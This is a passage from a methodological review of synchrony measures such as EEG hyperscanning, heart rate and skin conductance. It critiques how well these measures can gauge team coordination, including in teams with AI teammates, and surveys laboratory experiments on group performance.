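| Same task demands | Score stays high | Small shifts make little difference | Score stays high |
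| Matched movement, speech or breathing | Score falls, unless the task fixes the timing | Best delay follows the delay between the movements or turns | Score falls if people were matching each other by sight or sound |
| Chance or artefact | Chance scores stay the same, but noise from shared equipment disappears | Chance gives no consistent delay, and shared noise usually gives none at all | Little change |

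Real pairs may therefore show more synchrony than pseudo-pairs because of mutual adjustment, matched movement, or an alarm that only one team heard. A delay between two people's signals does not identify the cause either. Side-by-side work is the most informative comparison because it keeps the room, equipment and events the same, although people in the same room may still influence each other without meaning to.

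### The strict definition of synchronisation

In 1665 Christiaan Huygens reported that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same support came to swing in exactly opposite directions, regardless of how he started them. Each pendulum moved the support slightly, which nudged the other. Physicists based their definition of synchronisation on cases like this. Hamilton and colleagues state it as phase-locked behaviour between self-sustained oscillators that arises through their interaction. Each oscillator must keep its own rhythm when alone, and each must change its timing in response to the other.

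Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, uses the clocks to describe three other situations that can look the same. An outside force may drive both clocks, or one clock may drive the other without being influenced in return. Or two identical clocks may hang in separate rooms and keep a nearly constant phase difference for some time because they run at the same speed, which Burgess calls coincidental synchrony. Huygens discovered that his clocks shifted until they were aligned, which clocks in separate rooms would not do.

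Most team data do not meet the strict definition. The heartbeat and breathing are self-sustained rhythms, but team researchers usually analyse heart rate, which drifts without a regular cycle. Skin conductance has no regular cycle either. Alpha waves oscillate, but in short bursts whose source in the brain typically stays stable for less than a second. Even when both people have a clear rhythm, the analyst has to show that each changed because of the other. Hamilton and colleagues reserve the term "true synchronization" for the few cases in which researchers have identified a mechanism for this, normally with computational modelling, and call everything else "measured synchrony".

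The measure can give a supervisor useful information even if it doesn't involve two oscillators, as the definition requires. But we can't infer from the physics of Huygens's clocks, which exchanged energy through their support, that two synchronised people are exchanging anything.

Burgess proposes a looser definition for brain research, under which two oscillators are synchronised if departures from the regular cycle in one carry information about departures in the other. This excludes the clocks in separate rooms but not common input, because an alarm that disturbs two people's brain rhythms in the same way would produce matching departures.

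### Connections between people who never met

Burgess tested several measures on pairs of artificial alpha rhythms with an average frequency of 10 Hz, separately varying how strongly the two rhythms were related and how regular each one was. When the rhythms were unrelated and about as regular as real EEG, a good measure should have given a score near zero, but coherence was 0.65 and phase locking value was 0.58. Partial directed coherence, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict the other, was 0.19. In simulations with no delay between the rhythms, the true relationship accounted for about 16% of the variation in phase locking value, while the rhythms' regularity accounted for 76%.

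Phase locking value is high when the difference between two phases varies little. Burgess explains the problem with the formula for the variance of a difference between two ordinary variables, where ρ is their correlation and SD is the standard deviation:

Var(x − y) = Var(x) + Var(y) − 2ρ × SD(x) × SD(y)

The difference between two rhythms has a variance of 0.5 if both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.75, but also if both variances are 0.25 and the correlation is zero. By this measure, two steady but unrelated rhythms can therefore look the same as two irregular but strongly related ones.

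The problem also appeared in human recordings. Burgess combined EEG from ten adults, each recorded separately, into 45 pseudo-pairs, so no link between their brains could be real. With 28 electrodes on each head, every pair had 784 possible links. The analysis compared resting with eyes open to resting with eyes closed, and the second before a picture of a face appeared to the second after it.

Phase locking value nevertheless rose significantly in 170 alpha links when people closed their eyes, and in 145 theta links (4 to 8 Hz) after the face appeared, about a fifth of all possible links in each case. These links remained significant after correction for the number of tests because the correction guards against random errors, and the recordings really did resemble each other. Closing the eyes strengthens almost everyone's alpha rhythm, and a stronger rhythm is more regular.

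The same thing could happen in a comparison between human and AI teammates. If operators spend more time looking at a screen when they work with an AI, their alpha rhythms may weaken. Their synchrony would then appear to fall even if they coordinated just as well.

Burgess recommended circular correlation instead, because it measures whether the two phases depart from their averages together:

r = Σ sin(φₜ − φ̄) sin(ψₜ − ψ̄) / √[ Σ sin²(φₜ − φ̄) × Σ sin²(ψₜ − ψ̄) ]

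In the simulations with no delay between the rhythms, the true relationship accounted for 99% of the variation in this measure. The measure also produced only a few false links in the pseudo-pairs. Researchers adopted it as a safer alternative, but *Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies* (Zimmermann, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) found a fault in how they apply it. The formula needs an average phase, φ̄ or ψ̄, and a continuous rhythm has no meaningful one, just as the hand of a clock has no average direction over twelve hours. Moving the window by a single reading, less than four milliseconds, can sharply change the calculated average and so change the score.

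Zimmermann and colleagues recommend an adjusted formula for signals of this kind:

r_adj = (R₋ − R₊) / ( 2 √[ Σ sin²(φₜ − φ̄) × Σ sin²(ψₜ − ψ̄) ] )

R₋ is the length of the sum of arrows whose angles are the phase differences φₜ − ψₜ, and R₊ is calculated the same way from the phase sums φₜ + ψₜ. In strongly related simulated signals, a shift of one reading changed the original score about 30 times as much as the adjusted score.

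The adjusted measure is stable, but it probably shares the phase locking value's sensitivity to regular rhythms, which Burgess was trying to avoid. R₋ is the phase locking value multiplied by the number of readings, *T*. In filtered EEG, each person's phases nearly always spread evenly around the circle, so each sum of squared sines is about *T*/2 and the bottom of the fraction is about *T*. R₊ is close to zero for two rhythms of similar speed. The adjusted score is then almost equal to the phase locking value, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that the two correlated above 0.99.

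### People whose rhythms run at different speeds

Phase measures have a further problem when two people's natural rhythms differ. Avendano-Diaz, Sothmann and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-brain functional connectivity*, simulated one person with an alpha rhythm at 10 Hz and another whose rhythm ranged from 6 to 14 Hz in steps of 0.1 Hz. Phase locking value and coherence dropped rapidly as the difference between the two frequencies grew. Six choices of measure gave the same pattern, and adjusting the frequency band to suit the two people did not help.

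Avendano-Diaz and colleagues calculate from published figures for adults at rest that 51.6% of random pairs differ in frequency by more than 1 Hz and 94.8% by more than 0.1 Hz. When they drew 30 pairs from this distribution, only two had phase locking values close to the value for matched frequencies.

They treat the matched score as the accurate one and the lower scores as errors. But neither simulated person influenced the timing of the other's rhythm, so the high score for matched frequencies is a case of Burgess's clocks in separate rooms. On this reading, the simulation shows that phase locking value partly measures how similar two people's natural rhythms are. A supervisor comparing two teams could mistake a difference in that similarity for a difference in teamwork. Comparing a pair with its own earlier scores would reduce the problem, though a person's peak frequency also changes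 somewhat with the task. The effect should also be smaller with real rhythms, which are less steady than the simulated ones.

An alternative is to correlate the strength of the two rhythms over time and ignore their phases. In the simulation this amplitude measure stayed stable at every frequency, but both people's rhythms had been given exactly the same rises and falls in strength, which made high scores almost inevitable. The 2025 preprint of *Inter-brain functional connectivity* described the measure as "offering more reliable connectivity estimates", but in the published article Avendano-Diaz and colleagues say that researchers should test it with different amounts of real coupling and with common causes before relying on it. A shared stimulus can raise amplitude correlation just as it can raise the other measures.

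### Same moment, different content

For a supervisor, it matters whether two people understand the situation the same way. Varlet and Grootswagers (2024), in *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses*, tested a very simple version of this. They took EEG recordings from 48 people who had each looked at pictures of 40 kinds of object, such as bees and benches, and drew 24 pseudo-pairs at random. In one condition, they lined up each pair's recordings as if both people had seen the same object at the same moment. In the other, they shuffled the objects, as if the two people had usually seen different objects at the same moment. They repeated this 10,000 times with new pairs.

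Inter-brain synchrony hardly changed. Even at the most favourable moment, around 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, it differed significantly between conditions in only about half of the simulations. Much of the brain's response is triggered by a picture appearing at all, and only a small part depends on what the picture shows.

The recordings did contain the information, though. For each person, Varlet and Grootswagers also made a table of how differently the brain responded to each pair of objects, then compared the tables between people. This method, called representational similarity analysis, detected the shuffling in more than 80% of simulations. It needs many known stimuli at known times, which are available in a laboratory but not during a search of a burning building.

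These results affect how to interpret pseudo-pairs. Earlier studies found that synchrony fell when they shuffled trials or partners, and took this as a sign that the real partners shared something. Varlet and Grootswagers think the shuffling probably disrupted the timing of events. If so, a real pair can show more synchrony than its pseudo-pairs because both members heard each instruction at the same moment, even if they understood it differently. For example, the commander and the safety officer could both react to "check the room on the left" while facing in opposite directions.

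Varlet and Grootswagers go further and conclude that inter-brain synchrony cannot be a causal mechanism of social interaction, because such a mechanism would have to carry content as well as timing. Müller, Ohström and Lindenberger (2021), in *Interactive brains, social minds*, instead call synchrony "an important and inevitable mechanism of interpersonal action coordination". The simulations do not seem strong enough to rule out a causal role. They involved no interaction, and a mechanism that aligned only timing might still help two people lift a stretcher. Novembre and Iannetti (2021), in *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can*, argue that recordings cannot settle the question and that researchers have to stimulate both brains. Low sensitivity to content is a problem for a gauge of team state whether or not synchrony is causal.

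### Choices in the analysis

Researchers can analyse the same recordings in many defensible ways, which makes many of these problems worse. Burgess's pseudo-pairs had 784 links in each of five frequency bands, or 3,920 possible results. Without a correction, about 196 of these would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A correction can account for the tests that researchers report, but not for analyses they tried and left out.

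Window length is one of the analysis choices that most affect synchrony scores. EEG researchers often use one-second windows. Zimmermann and colleagues varied the length from 0.1 to 20 seconds, using both simulated signals and recordings from 18 pairs playing a mirror game. The players either synchronised their hand movements while watching each other or moved individually without seeing each other. Short windows gave much higher scores. In the recordings, three-second segments of individual movement scored about 0.23, and scores levelled off only at around 5 to 10 seconds, at about 0.12 in both conditions.

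Long windows are not always best either. When Zimmermann and colleagues simulated coupling that came in bursts, the best window was about as long as a burst, but an analyst watching a team does not know this length in advance.

In the mirror game, the researchers expected pairs who were synchronising their movements to have higher inter-brain synchrony than pairs who were moving individually, but they found no significant difference. Comparisons with pseudo-pairs gave consistent results. The researchers examined only one electrode site and the alpha band, so there may have been a difference at other sites or in other frequency bands. Still, a conventional analysis detected no significant difference even in this favourable case, where two people were continuously watching and matching each other.

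Signal strength may have contributed. Alpha waves over the movement areas of the brain weaken when people move, and noise then makes their phase harder to estimate. In simulations, adding noise lowered the scores of related signals until they resembled those of unrelated signals. Comparing an active team with a resting one could therefore hide real coupling, though Burgess's results show how a similar comparison can make coupling appear where there is none. Which error occurs depends on whether any real coupling exists and on how the task changes each person's rhythm.

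The way EEG recordings are cleaned can also affect synchrony scores. Pili, Provenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the impact of manual and automatic EEG pre-processing methods*, cleaned recordings from 31 mothers and their infants twice, once with an automated procedure and once with a manual version of it. The automated version removed less data and gave significantly higher phase locking values in the theta band but not in alpha. Leftover blinks or movements might explain the higher scores, but the study had no known true value to show which version was more accurate. This is a practical concern for live monitoring, which would have to rely on automated cleaning.

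There is little agreement on how to make these choices. *Confronting the connectivity crisis in human M/EEG research* reports that researchers rarely compare connectivity measures on common test data, and calls for them to do so together. Until they do, a team's score is hard to interpret unless the researchers fixed the frequency band, window and cleaning method before seeing the results.

### Better controls and a falsifiable definition

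Researchers who defend hyperscanning accept much of this criticism but argue that careful experiments can deal with it. In *A practical guide to EEG hyperscanning in joint action research*, Zamm, Loehr and colleagues (2024) give the example of two musicians playing at 90 beats per minute. Their behaviour and brain activity could be identical whether they are following the same metronome or agreed on the tempo beforehand. Zamm and colleagues recommend measuring a baseline in which the partners perform the same actions individually, and keeping signal quality similar across conditions.

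Experimenters can also briefly remove the shared stimulus. Gugnowska, Novembre and colleagues (2022), in *Endogenous sources of interbrain synchrony in duetting pianists*, recorded pianists playing duets that contained a silent pause. Shared sound cannot directly drive both brains during the pause, so similar brain activity at that point might reflect a common plan for what comes next. It could also occur if two pianists who had learned the same score at the same tempo each counted through the pause without adjusting to the other.

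Cassioli and colleagues give the most explicit reply. They define inter-brain synchrony as the statistical dependence between interacting people's brain signals that remains after accounting for common stimuli, movement, attention and randomness. They propose testing for it by recording people while they do a task alone, watch others do it, and do it together. Synchrony should be highest when people do the task together. They also recommend measuring arousal with heart rate, skin conductance or pupil size, to check whether greater attention explains the difference. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations would take about 55 pairs.

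This makes the idea easier to refute, because researchers would have good reason to give it up if the joint condition repeatedly failed to score higher. A positive result would be less decisive, because anything the controls missed would count as synchrony. Participants in the watching condition may also discuss what they see, so they are already interacting, and subtracting this condition could remove some of the effect researchers are looking for.

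The definition also has an internal tension. Cassioli and colleagues say that brains can influence each other only through the senses. But people can see and hear each other only through behaviour, such as speech, gaze and gesture, and the definition excludes dependence that behaviour induces. It is unclear how much dependence could remain. The proposed comparisons would also be hard to use in a workplace, because a supervisor can't stop a rescue to have each team member repeat the search alone.

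### Whether a proxy needs the right cause

Another reply is that synchrony may be useful even if brains do not influence each other directly, as long as it shows whether people are processing the same things in similar ways. Varlet and Grootswagers attribute this argument to a 2021 paper by Antonia Hamilton. Plenty of useful measures do not identify a cause; a thermometer, for example, can show that a patient is ill without showing why.

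The experiment with educational videos supports the argument. The viewers watched alone, so the similarity between them came from the video, and it was still related to learning. The measure worked as a proxy for attention. But every viewer had the same input at the same times, which is rarely true of a team at work.

A simple model shows what can happen when the input changes. Suppose that each person's signal combines a response to shared events with private fluctuations that have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to the other person's. *V* is the variance of the shared events, and *g* is how strongly both people respond to them, which rises with attention. The correlation between the two signals is:

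r = g²V / (g²V + 1)

| Phase of the task | Attentive pair (g = 1) | Distracted pair (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Many shared events (V = 4) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Few shared events (V = 0.25) | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The people in the model do not interact. Within each phase, the attentive pair scores higher than the distracted pair, so the score works as a proxy for attention. But an attentive pair in the quiet phase scores lower than a distracted pair in the busy phase. If a supervisor set an alert at 0.65 during the busy phase, it would go off as soon as the work became quiet, even if the pair's attention had not changed.

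The supervisor could set a separate threshold for each phase. That is feasible in a training simulator, where the instructor controls the events. In open-ended work, the supervisor would have to know how much shared input the team was receiving at each moment and how strongly people normally respond to it.

Good teamwork can also reduce shared input. When the commander logs victims while the safety officer watches the gas reading, they are dividing the work sensibly but attending to different things. An AI teammate might also affect how much input people share. If it announces everything to the whole team, people would have more events in common than if it sends each person a separate message, so two teams could differ in synchrony even if they coordinated equally well.

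To serve as a proxy, synchrony must also change in a consistent direction with whatever it stands for. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* (2024) questions the common expectation that people who are more engaged with each other will be more synchronised, and suggests that engagement may sometimes reduce synchrony. *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction* says that two people's neural activity can align while their emotions diverge.

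The search-and-rescue exercise shows why the cause of synchrony can matter. The more synchronised teams may have found fewer victims because they stopped more often to discuss where to go, which left less time to search. During these stops, both members would have been standing still and listening to the same conversation, which could have raised their synchrony. If this is right, synchrony was an indirect measure of pauses.

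## Laboratory experiments on heart rate and skin conductance in human teams

For a supervisor to use synchrony to judge how a team is doing, it should differ between teams that do well and teams that do badly at the same task. Researchers have tested this with autonomic signals for more than 20 years.

### Early studies of "physiological compliance"

The early studies call synchrony "physiological compliance". *Social Cybernetics of Team Performance Variability*, by Henning, Bizarro and colleagues, sets out the theory behind the idea. When two people work together, each reacts to the other's movements, and those movements also change how much energy the body uses. If they continuously adjust to each other, their physiology should therefore become similar.

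In 2001, Robert Henning and colleagues measured physiological compliance in pairs who shared a tracking task. Elkins (2007), in *Physiological Compliance During Team Performance*, reports that pairs with higher compliance made smaller errors. Compliance was unrelated to how the two people moved their joysticks, which counts against matched movement as the explanation. In *Social-Psychophysiological Compliance as a Predictor of Future Team Performance*, Henning and Korbelak (2005) had 16 pairs steer a virtual object along a path, with one person controlling its horizontal position and the other its vertical position. At a random point, the controls swapped, reversed, or did both. Higher correlation between partners' heart signals predicted smaller errors, but not how severely the object hit the walls.

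Elkins used a more physical task, in which four-man teams cleared rooms, shot armed opponents with simulated weapons and identified unarmed people. The analysis used heart data from two members of each of ten teams. The five better teams had higher physiological compliance than the five worse teams on some measures. *Physiological compliance and team performance* (Elkins, Muth and colleagues, 2009) reports the clearest difference as t(8) = −2.31, p = 0.03. That p-value appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test gives about 0.05. Elkins's thesis also reports six correlations between compliance and the teams' actual scores. These ranged from −0.13 to 0.14, so the evidence for a link depends on splitting the teams into two groups.

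### Drumming to a steady or an unpredictable beat

In *Physiological and Behavioral Synchrony Predict Group Cohesion and Performance*, Gordon, Gilboa and colleagues (2020) manipulated how well groups could coordinate. They seated 51 groups of three students around an electronic drum set, gave each student a pad and told them not to talk. Every group drummed for four minutes to a beat from loudspeakers. Half heard a steady beat, and the other half heard a tempo that kept changing and was practically impossible to follow. The students then rated their group's cohesion, rested for five minutes and improvised together for four. The researchers had usable heart data from 47 groups.

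The steady beat led members to strike their drums together more often (about 440 times, against 318 with the changing tempo) and to rate their group as more cohesive (4.26 against 3.85 on a six-point scale). But it made no difference to the synchrony of their heartbeats. The average correlation between members' heartbeat intervals was 0.17 with the steady beat and 0.16 with the changing one, and was higher than at rest in both conditions.

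Heart synchrony still predicted cohesion after Gordon and colleagues controlled for the type of beat, prior acquaintance and musical knowledge. They estimated that a group one standard deviation higher in synchrony would rate its cohesion about a quarter of a point higher, and that the steady beat added nearly half a point.

Heart synchrony during the drumming task also predicted how often members struck their drums within 30 milliseconds of each other in the later improvisation. Together with the type of beat, it explained 15% of the variation between groups. This is better evidence that synchrony predicts performance than the search-and-rescue result, because the synchrony came before the performance. But the estimate is imprecise, since one standard deviation more synchrony could correspond to anywhere from about 15 to 268 extra joint strikes. The count also rises when everyone drums faster,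 so an energetic group could score well without coordinating well. Its energy might also have raised its heart synchrony in the earlier task.

Real pairs had an average correlation of 0.14, against 0.05 for 9,732 pseudo-pairs. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the synchrony did not come from hearing a similar beat. However, the pseudo-pairs included nearly every possible pairing of people from different groups, so in about half of them one person must have heard the steady beat and the other the changing one. Pseudo-pairs from within each condition would have been a stricter baseline.

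### A decision with unevenly shared information

Sharika and colleagues used a hidden profile task, in which groups fail if they agree too easily. Strangers in groups of three to six had to pick the best of three candidates for a university post. The researchers told them that exactly one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally, but not that some facts had gone to only one member.

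| Candidate | What each of three members read | What the group knew in total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 strengths | 6 strengths |
| B | 6 strengths, 1 weakness | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| C | 6 strengths, 1 weakness | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

If each strength adds a point and each weakness subtracts one, these three members would each give A a score of 4 and B and C a score of 5. Any further members had only the shared facts, which favoured B and C even more strongly. When all the facts are combined, A scores 6 and B and C score 3 each. The group could reliably reach the right answer only if members mentioned the facts they alone knew and took seriously those that others mentioned.

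Each person read the information for ten minutes, sat quietly for a five-minute baseline recording, and then had up to 15 minutes to discuss it. Signal failure ruled out 12 of the 58 groups, and very short discussions ruled out two more. Of the remaining 44 groups, 23 chose correctly.

The researchers calculated recurrence measures from each group's heart rates and used them to predict whether the group had chosen correctly. Their classifier found the five most similar groups in its training data and predicted their more common outcome. They trained it on two-thirds of the groups, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different random divisions until they had 600 test results. They then did the same with other kinds of data.

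| Data given to the classifier | Median accuracy | Equivalent number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rates during discussion | 0.733 | 11 of 15 |
| Heart rates during discussion, plus questionnaires | 0.667 | 10 of 15 |
| Heart rates at rest | 0.600 | 9 of 15 |
| Length of discussion and group size | 0.571 | 8 of 14 |
| Questionnaires | 0.533 | 8 of 15 |
| Shuffled heart rates from the discussion | 0.500 | 7 of 14 |

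Each test used a third of the 44 groups, which is 14 or 15, so the advantage of discussion data over resting data is about two groups per test. Always guessing "correct" would be right about 52% of the time, or for about eight groups out of 15.

Sharika and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵ for the difference between discussion and rest, which greatly overstates the evidence. The significance test treated the 600 results as independent observations, but they all came from the same 44 groups, each of which appeared in 200 of the test sets. Running 6,000 tests would have made the p-value even smaller without adding any groups.

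An accuracy of 0.733 in 44 independent groups has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. If the errors from discussion data and resting data were unrelated, the two classifiers would disagree on about 20 groups, and the one using discussion data would be right in about 13 of them. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about a quarter of the time. If the classifiers tended to make the same errors, the evidence for a difference would be stronger, but the probability of getting it by chance would still be far above 10⁻⁴⁵.

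The comparison with questionnaires matters for incremental validity. After the discussion, members rated their psychological safety, which is how free they felt to voice an unpopular view, and several other aspects of teamwork. Predictions from these ratings were barely more accurate than always guessing "correct", and adding the ratings to the heart data did not improve its accuracy. Synchrony therefore outperformed the questionnaires, but they were weak predictors. The number of unshared facts that members mentioned aloud would be a more demanding comparison. There were only nine such facts, and the researchers had recorded every discussion on audio and video, but they did not include what people said in the comparison.

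It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Sharika and colleagues had expected successful groups to be more synchronised, because people who listen to each other should find it easier to disagree openly. But they acknowledge that the classifier's success does not depend on high or low values, so it can separate successful from unsuccessful groups even if neither kind has higher values overall. They also fixed every group's overall recurrence rate at 10%, so the rates in shorter windows reflect how a group's recurrence was spread over time more than its total amount.

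The researchers also did not test artificial groups made up of people from different discussions. The classifier may have detected something about each person's heart rate, such as how smoothly it changed, instead of a relation between people's heart rates. The shuffled data do not rule this out, because shuffling also destroys each person's own pattern.

Michael Platt, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that heart rate synchrony "can be a reliable, scalable measure" of team dynamics. The experiment did not measure reliability, since each group held only one discussion. It also lost a fifth of its groups to broken signals, even with people sitting down in a laboratory, which suggests the measure would be hard to scale. The article is more cautious than Platt and calls for replication in a larger sample.

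### Two methods applied to the same teams

Algumaei, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological Synchrony Predict Task Performance and Negative Emotional State*, asked whether the result depends on how the analyst computes synchrony. Teams of three defended a base in a computer game, with each player controlling a tank. Unidentified vehicles approached, some to attack the base and some to repair it. Each player saw a different number for every vehicle, and the vehicle was an enemy only if the three numbers added up to 30, so the players had to share their numbers before they could safely shoot. The researchers analysed 14 of the 17 teams, each of which played four 11-minute rounds.

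They calculated three measures from the heartbeats: the average time between beats and two kinds of heart rate variability. For each measure, they computed synchrony by pairwise cross-correlation and by recurrence analysis of the whole team.

Cross-correlation had no significant relationship with performance on any measure, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.08. Three of the 12 results from recurrence analysis were significant at the 5% level. All three were negative, the strongest at −0.41, so teams that repeated longer sequences of physiological states tended to defend the base less well. The choice of method therefore affected whether synchrony appeared unrelated to performance or linked to worse performance.

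Algumaei and colleagues conclude that recurrence analysis captures team dynamics better, but a significant result does not show that a method is more accurate, and this one may be unreliable. Only the strongest correlation would remain significant after a correction for all 15 tests. The analysis also treated 56 rounds as independent although they came from 14 teams. Each value summarised a minute of heartbeats, so a round supplied at most about 30 values per person, fewer than half the 68 readings that Sharika and colleagues needed for stable recurrence measures.

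Practice could also explain the negative link between synchrony and performance. Teams improved significantly from round to round. If synchrony is higher when a task is new, as the title of *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony During Dyadic Joint Action Is Increased by Task Novelty* states, it would fall as the players got used to the game. Synchrony and performance would then be negatively correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing teams within the same round would help to check this.

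The two methods agreed better on frustration. With both, more synchronised teams reported less of it, at least for the average gap between heartbeats. Teams with higher recurrence were therefore, if anything, less frustrated and less successful. A supervisor using synchrony to monitor morale could draw the opposite conclusion from one using it to monitor performance.

### Virtual reality, video calls and face-to-face work

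Many teams work remotely, and people supervising an AI system may too. In *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction* (2026), Streuber, Rogula and colleagues assigned 23 groups of three students to meet at a table, on a video call, or as avatars in a virtual office. Each group had five minutes to think of unusual uses for a brick and another five to fill in missing letters in words.

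Streuber and colleagues defined "synchrony" differently in this experiment. They calculated each person's heart rate variability over a few minutes and took the difference between members, counting a small difference as high synchrony. Two people with similar variability would count as highly synchronized even if their hearts never sped up or slowed down at the same moment. The researchers say they chose the measure to capture similar states, not moment-to-moment coupling.

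Members were physiologically more alike face to face and in virtual reality than on video. Virtual reality and face-to-face work did not differ significantly, but with only about eight groups in each condition, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Half of the eight measurement periods were rests before or after the tasks, and during the first rest the students sat in separate rooms and had not yet interacted. The reported effect of meeting format covers all eight periods, so part of it may reflect differences that existed before the groups met. Streuber and colleagues point out that students may also have moved less on video, but they did not record movement in that condition.

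More similar groups produced more ideas about the brick and a wider range of them. The strongest correlation was 0.33 in size. But the creativity scores belonged to 23 groups and the analysis used 67 individuals, so it counted most groups' scores three times. A correlation of 0.33 across 23 groups would have a p-value of about 0.12. When the researchers looked at each format separately, they found a link only in the face-to-face groups and only for the number of ideas.

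Virtual reality groups were about as synchronised as face-to-face groups but produced the fewest ideas, averaging 24.4, compared with 25.9 for video groups and 27.7 for face-to-face groups. These averages are not evidence that restoring synchrony restores performance.

### Positive, absent and negative links

In the joint-action study on task novelty, pairs tried to time a grasp together. Their heart rate synchrony was not associated with how closely they matched their timing, though the researchers caution that the sample may have been too small to detect a very small effect. Strang, Funke and colleagues (2014) studied cooperative play in *Physio-Behavioral Coupling in a Cooperative Team Task*. According to Algumaei and colleagues, the players in that study had different roles in the puzzle game Quadra, and the more synchronised pairs did worse.

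| Experiment | Task | Roles | Link with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henning and Korbelak | Steering one object | Each person controls one direction | Positive for path errors, none for collisions |
| Elkins and colleagues | Clearing rooms | Members sometimes split up | Positive when teams are split into better and worse; near zero as a correlation |
| Gordon and colleagues | Drumming, then improvising | Same role | Positive |
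| Streuber and colleagues | Brainstorming | Same role | Positive overall; within formats, only face to face |
| Sharika and colleagues | Choosing a candidate | Same role, different information | Predicts outcome, but direction unclear |
| *Task Novelty* study | Timing a grasp | Same goal | None found |
| Algumaei and colleagues | Defending a base | Same role, different information | Negative with recurrence, none with cross-correlation |
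| Strang and colleagues | Puzzle game | Different roles | Negative |

*Physiological attunement and flourishing*, a review, cites several experiments in which synchrony accompanied better group work, including one where pairs with more synchronised skin conductance cooperated more in a social dilemma game. It says that the findings "converge", but the passage does not mention the null and negative results, so it can give a more favourable impression than the full set of results would.

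The division of roles may be one reason for the mixed results. Among people with the same job, high synchrony could mean that everyone is doing their part, but among people with different jobs, it could mean that they are duplicating work or have all been drawn into one crisis. The puzzle game results fit this explanation, but two other results do not. The tank players had the same role yet showed a negative link, and the pairs steering an object had different controls yet showed a positive one.

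Whether people must act at the same time may matter more than whether they have different jobs. Henning, Bizarro and colleagues distinguish parallel work, in which everyone acts directly on the same system and sees the result, from serial work, in which information or actions pass from one person to the next. The two people steering the object were working in parallel, although they had different controls. The tank game was partly serial, because a player had to wait for the others' numbers before firing. This distinction fits the results somewhat better, but such distinctions are easy to find after seeing the results.

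Stress is another possible explanation, especially for skin conductance. In Aarhus University's *Physiological synchrony predicts team outcomes*, groups of three worked on a production task while researchers recorded their skin conductance and the activity of the muscles used in smiling. Groups with more synchronised skin conductance reported more tension, and groups that smiled in synchrony reported a more positive experience. Elkins describes a similar pattern in older research. In a 1964 study, skin conductance was more likely to be correlated in pairs who disliked each other, and in a 1983 study of 30 married couples, physiological linkage was stronger in distressed marriages.

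Synchrony may therefore reflect how intensely people are interacting, whether or not the interaction is going well. In *Physiological compliance for social gaming analysis*, Chanel, Kivikangas and Ravaja (2012) recorded 21 pairs playing a video game and found higher synchrony when the two players competed than when they cooperated. Intense interaction might help drummers keep together but distract people who need to concentrate on separate parts of a problem. Stress does not explain the tank game results as easily, because the more synchronised teams were less frustrated.

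The link between synchrony and performance could also become negative when a task needs dissent. Elkins warns that compliance might harm a design group, whose members are there to offer different views, and Nemmi and colleagues expect the same of brainstorming. However, the only brainstorming experiment here found a weak positive link. The hidden profile task should be the best test, because a group that agrees early will probably choose the wrong candidate, but the classifier did not show whether the successful groups were more or less synchronised.

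These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in almost everything, including the task, team size, signal and calculation. The tank game shows that the calculation alone can determine whether a link appears. A better test would have the same teams do one task with shared roles and with divided roles, in random order, using a synchrony measure fixed in advance. To learn whether synchrony itself helps or harms a team, researchers would also have to change it and see whether performance changes too. Gordon and colleagues came closest to doing this, but their steady beat changed the drumming without changing the synchrony between hearts.

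## Laboratory hyperscanning of human teams

Experiments on brain signals, like those on the heart and skin, have linked synchrony to better performance in some cases, worse performance in others, and neither in the rest. But some brain researchers have also tried to change synchrony by stimulating one or both partners while they work together.

### Whether synchrony shows that people are working together

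If inter-brain synchrony measures teamwork, it should be higher in a team than among people who work separately in the same room. In *Inter-brain synchrony in teams predicts collective performance*, Reinero, Dikker and Van Bavel (2020) tested this with 174 students in 44 groups of up to four. They randomly assigned half of the groups to work as teams and half as individuals. Team members chose a team name, tapped the table to a beat while facing one another, and could win $200 to share equally. The others chose personal code names, tapped on their own legs while sitting back to back, and competed for $50 each.

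Everyone wore a portable EEG headset and did the same six tasks on laptops at the same times. They answered questions about a photograph from memory, typed out a passage, thought of uses for a brick, unscrambled words, solved a sudoku, and ranked items they would need after a plane crash in winter. Nobody could talk, but team members could send chat messages and see one another's edits.

The team treatment affected how people felt and behaved. Team members rated their identification with the group at 68 out of 100, against 54 for the individuals. In a money-sharing game afterwards, 74% of team members gave the full amount to the group, against 51% of the individuals. But average synchrony did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Without a correction for each group's score at rest, the individuals were more synchronised, mostly because their groups already had higher scores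 before the assignment. A supervisor who compared two teams' uncorrected scores could mistake a chance difference like this for a difference in teamwork.

In *Analysis of inter-brain synchrony in group-based electroencephalography to assess task-dependent interactions*, Kennedy, Shields and colleagues (2026) also found no difference in synchrony between joint and separate work. Ten groups of three played a card game called The Mind. Each player held five cards with numbers from 1 to 50, and the group had to lay them all in ascending order without talking or signalling. For comparison, each player worked alone on a different paper puzzle. The synchrony score came from the combinations of electrodes whose activity was most similar across the three people.

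| Condition | Average synchrony |
|---|---|
| Card game | 0.186 |
| Separate puzzles | 0.177 |
| Rest | 0.157 |
| Players from different groups, combined artificially | 0.029 |

About four-fifths of the gap in score between the card game and the artificial groups was already present at rest. Most of the score may therefore have come from sharing a session, with the same room, sounds and equipment, rather than from cooperating.

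Two earlier analyses of data from the same laboratory had found more synchrony in the card game than in the other conditions, but they used recordings of different lengths, and shorter recordings gave higher scores. When Kennedy and colleagues used the same length for every condition, the card game no longer showed more synchrony than the puzzles.

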